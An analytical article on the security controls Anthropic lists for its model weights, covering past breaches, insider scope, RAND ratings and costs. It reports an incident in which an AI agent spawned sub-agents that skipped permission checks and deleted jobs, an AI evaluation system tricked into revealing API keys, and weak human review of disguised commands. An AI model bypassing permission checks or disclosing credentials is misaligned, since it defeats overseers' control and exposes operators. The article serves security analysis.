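Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten "notable" controls for model weights. They apply to models under ASL-3, the stronger of the two sets of safeguards Anthropic uses. The last column of the table matches each control with a past case in which it might have helped. Anthropic doesn't make these comparisons.

| Control | What it does | Past case in which it might have helped |
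|---|---|---|
| Traffic caps | Limit how fast data can leave sensitive systems | The alleged theft of 10 petabytes from Tianjin |
| Two-person approval | A second employee must approve access to weights | LastPass, where one engineer's vault held everything the thief still lacked |
| Software allowlist | Staff devices run only approved programs | Bybit, where the attack began with a fake stock simulator on a supplier's laptop |
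| Hardware security keys | Logins work only on the genuine site | The fake login pages that BlackFile used |
| Approved devices | Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems with weights | LastPass, where the thief took over a home computer |
| Storage limits | Cloud rules stop anyone from saving weights outside Anthropic's own storage | Ding's uploads to a personal account, if the rules had covered documents |
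| Hourly logins | Holders of powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Break-ins with stolen tokens, except the fastest |
| Network segmentation | Barriers separate sensitive systems from the rest | Aurora, which spread from one employee's computer to Google's source code |
| Central monitoring | Automatic alarms search combined logs for odd patterns | F5, where an intruder reportedly stayed for over a year |
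| Location rules | Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks, even with valid credentials | Salesloft Drift, where thieves used stolen tokens from rented servers |

Hardware keys, approved devices, hourly logins, location rules and two-person approval all make credentials harder to steal or less useful to a thief. Half the controls on the list therefore address stolen credentials, the route that ranks first for criminals. Most of the others hinder a thief who is already inside.

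Anthropic's list of notable controls doesn't include patching software, vetting suppliers or searching people who leave a data centre. The company probably does some of each. It names supply-chain and physical attacks among the six categories of threat it plans for, and it has tried to align its security programme with general standards such as ISO 27001, which cover suppliers, known software flaws and physical security.

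Anthropic says the programme protects ASL-3 weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It excludes three groups:

- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new combinations of attacks or by recruiting an insider
- about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, which could build new attacks around zero-days
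- "sophisticated insiders"

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic's definition does not depend on skill. It includes any insider who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. A Larkfield researcher who copies a folder she is allowed to open would count as sophisticated. The exclusion therefore covers theft by insiders using their own permissions, which is the top-ranked route for lone insiders and the only ranking made with high confidence.

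Such an insider would still have to get past two-person approval, the storage limits and the traffic caps, but Anthropic doesn't promise that these controls are enough to stop one.

### Which routes the controls cover

In this table, "covered" means that at least one listed control deals directly with the route. It doesn't mean that the control works.

| Route | Coverage | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
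| Phishing and stolen credentials | Covered | An intruder working from inside an approved device; help-desk resets |
| Insiders using their own permissions | Partly covered | Staff with access to systems that process weights are out of scope |
| Insiders whom a state recruits or plants | Partly covered | Out of scope; Anthropic doesn't describe how it vets staff |
| Software flaws | Partly covered | Patching not described; states with new zero-day attacks out of scope |
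| Suppliers and software packages | Partly covered | Supplier checks not described |
| Sending weights out over the network | Covered | The size of the cap is not public |
| Carrying weights out on a drive | Not described | Searches and device bans |
| Using a model with a stolen API key | Not described | The list is about copying weights, not misusing a model |

The entry for suppliers overstates the protection an allowlist gives. An allowlist can block a malicious program, but the malicious versions of LiteLLM ran inside Python, which any AI developer would have to approve.

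The list also fits Anthropic's own history worst on suppliers. The contractors who used Mythos Preview and the Cathedral agents that reached Anthropic's business systems both got in through products or services outside its core systems. Neither obtained model weights, so Anthropic could reasonably answer that its controls protected what they were meant to protect.

Anthropic has tightened its defences since February. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, when the security team decided that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters except what had been allowed, and made internal services prove their identity to each other. These changes help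 against an intruder already on the network and against some insiders.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to keep API keys outside the test environment. The criminal group GTG-50020 stole keys by tricking an evaluation vendor's AI system into disclosing them, which would not have worked if the system had no access to the keys.

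### What a published list can't show

Two-person approval is the listed control that bears most directly on insiders, because a theft would need two willing thieves. In Sella Nevo's example of 50 trusted employees, each with a 2% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 64%. The chance that at least two are is about 26%, and those two would also have to find each other.

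The benefit disappears if the second person approves requests without looking. Anthropic has seen this happen with its coding tool, which asks staff to check many of the commands Claude writes before the computer runs them. Anthropic acknowledges that this check seems weak against harmful commands with even simple disguises, probably because almost every command staff see is harmless. Someone who approves honest requests for weights all day could become just as careless.

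Monitoring can have gaps that a one-line description doesn't reveal. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's August risk report in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and people found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake, but it has no record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, although its monitoring of AI agents still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

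According to the same blog post, the August list has the same ten controls as February's, and Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The redaction is sensible because publishing the caveats would help thieves, but it means outsiders can't tell how serious any of the caveats is.

Anthropic's list also omits the size of the traffic cap, the number of people who can request access to weights, how often staff make exceptions, and what these measures cost. Without the cap's size, readers can't tell whether it would delay a thief for ten days or a few hours.

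An independent review could check such details without publishing them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

### What other developers describe

In a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that more than one person had to approve access to stored weights and that the research network could connect only to approved internet addresses. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 adds supply-chain security and independent audits, mostly as principles. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also begun using fingerprint scans for some rooms, keeping some technology on offline computers, and limiting which staff could discuss new algorithms.

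Those last measures fit the record of insider theft better than anything on Anthropic's list, because they deal with rooms and conversations. They did not prevent the alleged bugging of an OpenAI conference room in 2026.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends levels of protection based on what a model can do, but doesn't list controls. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. This gives a developer a target before a dangerous model exists, but outsiders can't tell from it which routes to theft Google has closed.

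xAI published a broad assurance. In its risk framework of August 2025, the company stated that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. That same month it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li for allegedly copying files. An employee is a non-state attacker too, although nobody has alleged that Li took weights.

All these documents are more than a year old, and the companies may do much more now. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. Former intelligence officers know how states recruit people, and the published controls barely address such recruitment.

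### The reported RAND ratings

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level that should stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. The newspaper's sources for the rating were two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report.

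Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match what they say about the dangers of AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her view that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

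Anthropic disputed the way the newspaper characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can miss a strong control that a company keeps secret or fail to notice that a published one has stopped working. Such a rating could therefore be too low or too high.

But Anthropic's own description leads to nearly the same rating. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and Anthropic doesn't promise to stop those with access to the systems that process weights, so it falls at least partly short of SL3. It is ahead in other respects. For example, it limits outgoing traffic, and RAND places hardware-enforced limits of that kind at SL4. A single rating hides this unevenness, and RAND gave a similar warning when it put gangs and disloyal employees in one class.

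Any company at SL3 is by definition vulnerable to governments. The story does not report a break-in, although headlines such as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) can make it sound that way. Faisal notes that Anthropic had already said in August that sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks were out of scope, and that no frontier developer met that bar.

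Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, made a similar criticism in 2024. After meeting insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, it concluded that some leading developers had "pitiful" protection against espionage, in the words of The Washington Times (2024). Gladstone didn't use the same scale, so comparing the two verdicts doesn't show how much security improved between them.

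### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post about the company's safety policy, started an argument that is largely about the meaning of "insider". The policy in force in 2025 promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams and against employees with no access to systems that process weights. The promise did not cover insiders who had such access or could request it.

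Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models of their own. Some of these companies' executives and technicians can access the machines that run Claude, or could order someone else to do so. Either way of classifying these people creates a problem for Anthropic.

If they aren't insiders, a group of them acting for their employer is a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic promised to resist. The critic thinks Anthropic probably can't, because a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could read the weights while a machine was using them.

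If people at competing companies, such as an executive at Google, count as insiders, Anthropic may have kept its promise, but only because the policy excludes insiders. A reader of the policy would be unlikely to guess that the term covers such people. The critic estimated that hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, might fall into this group.

An Anthropic employee replied that "sophisticated insiders" meant people with authorised access to the weights. On that reading most cloud staff are in scope, and the employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them. But the employee wasn't responsible for that judgement, didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners, and couldn't explain the policy's wording even after asking colleagues. The policy's wording fits the critic's reading better, since it refers to access to "systems that process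 model weights" and not to permission to open the weights.

They also disagreed about the facts. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its own staff could not read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the design that would undermine this. The critic answered that attackers with physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its security, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand them. Both could be right, because a system can keep administrators out without stopping someone who takes the machine apart.

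Whether Anthropic broke its promise therefore depends on details of its partners' security that aren't public. There is no evidence that any of the three companies has tried to take the weights. The critic has shown that the promise was unclear, which is a weaker charge than the one in the post's title but still a serious one for a document meant to hold a company to account.

Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy. The new version drops the fixed list of required controls, which Anthropic found "overly rigid", so outsiders have fewer specific commitments to check. The February report keeps the definition based on access to systems and still excludes those ten or so non-state groups with a state's resources. Google and Microsoft might be among the ten, since they can surely find zero-days, but a promise to resist corporate spies would mean little if it left out the largest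 corporations.

### What stronger protection would cost

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures address the theft routes that rank highest for state attackers. They could also slow research, because AI researchers constantly install outside software, move large files and read each other's work.

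The effort Anthropic began in April gives some idea of the resources that better security requires. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training to work on safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If each engineer was away for two and a half months, the effort took about 31 years of engineering time, not counting the researchers' time or the product delays. The August report, which covers events up to mid-July, still listed states and sophisticated insiders as out of scope.

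A rough calculation shows when slowing research to improve security is worthwhile. Suppose stronger security slowed research by 5% and halved the rate of theft from one every four years, the invented rate used in the earlier comparison of routes. Each year it would prevent 0.125 thefts and delay research by 0.05 years, so it would be worthwhile if each theft set the developer back by more than 0.4 years (0.05 ÷ 0.125). A theft that gave a competitor the developer's best model might well do that. But if thefts were ten times rarer, the break-even point would be four years, and few companies would accept the slowdown for commercial reasons alone.

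A developer's commercial reasons for protecting its model don't account for most of the harm a theft could cause. If someone used a stolen model for cyberattacks or to help make a weapon, the victims would mostly be people with no connection to the developer. A company that slows down to protect them also risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. The best argument for Neuberger's position is that a rule binding every developer removes that disadvantage, at least among companies in the same country.

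The risk is probably also growing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies, and as models improve faster than defences do. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes suspected Chinese hackers using an AI tool called Artex to break into the systems of several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with AI companies. This would help, since the public never learns of many state attacks, but the break-ins suggest that the government struggles to protect itself from the same attackers.

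AI developers have secrets other than weights to protect. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. US authorities said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). A spy who learned how such a discovery worked might still be able to use it against data that other countries believe is safe. A mathematical method could fit in a few pages, so a cap on outgoing traffic would not protect it. The developer would have to limit who knows about it, which is the kind of restriction researchers dislike most.

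Some improvements would barely slow research, though. Guards can search people leaving a data centre without delaying an experiment. Researchers who can use weights through an interface lose little if they can no longer copy them, and staff can drop a supplier they don't need. These measures deal with insiders and suppliers, where the published controls are thinnest, and they would be worth having even if developers still couldn't reach SL4. Disconnecting research systems from the internet is much more disruptive, so it makes sense to start with the systems that hold the most capable models.

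Anthropic may soon have an opportunity to do some of the disruptive security work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) reports that the company has delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027. Rebuilding a training cluster's network is less disruptive when no training run needs the cluster.
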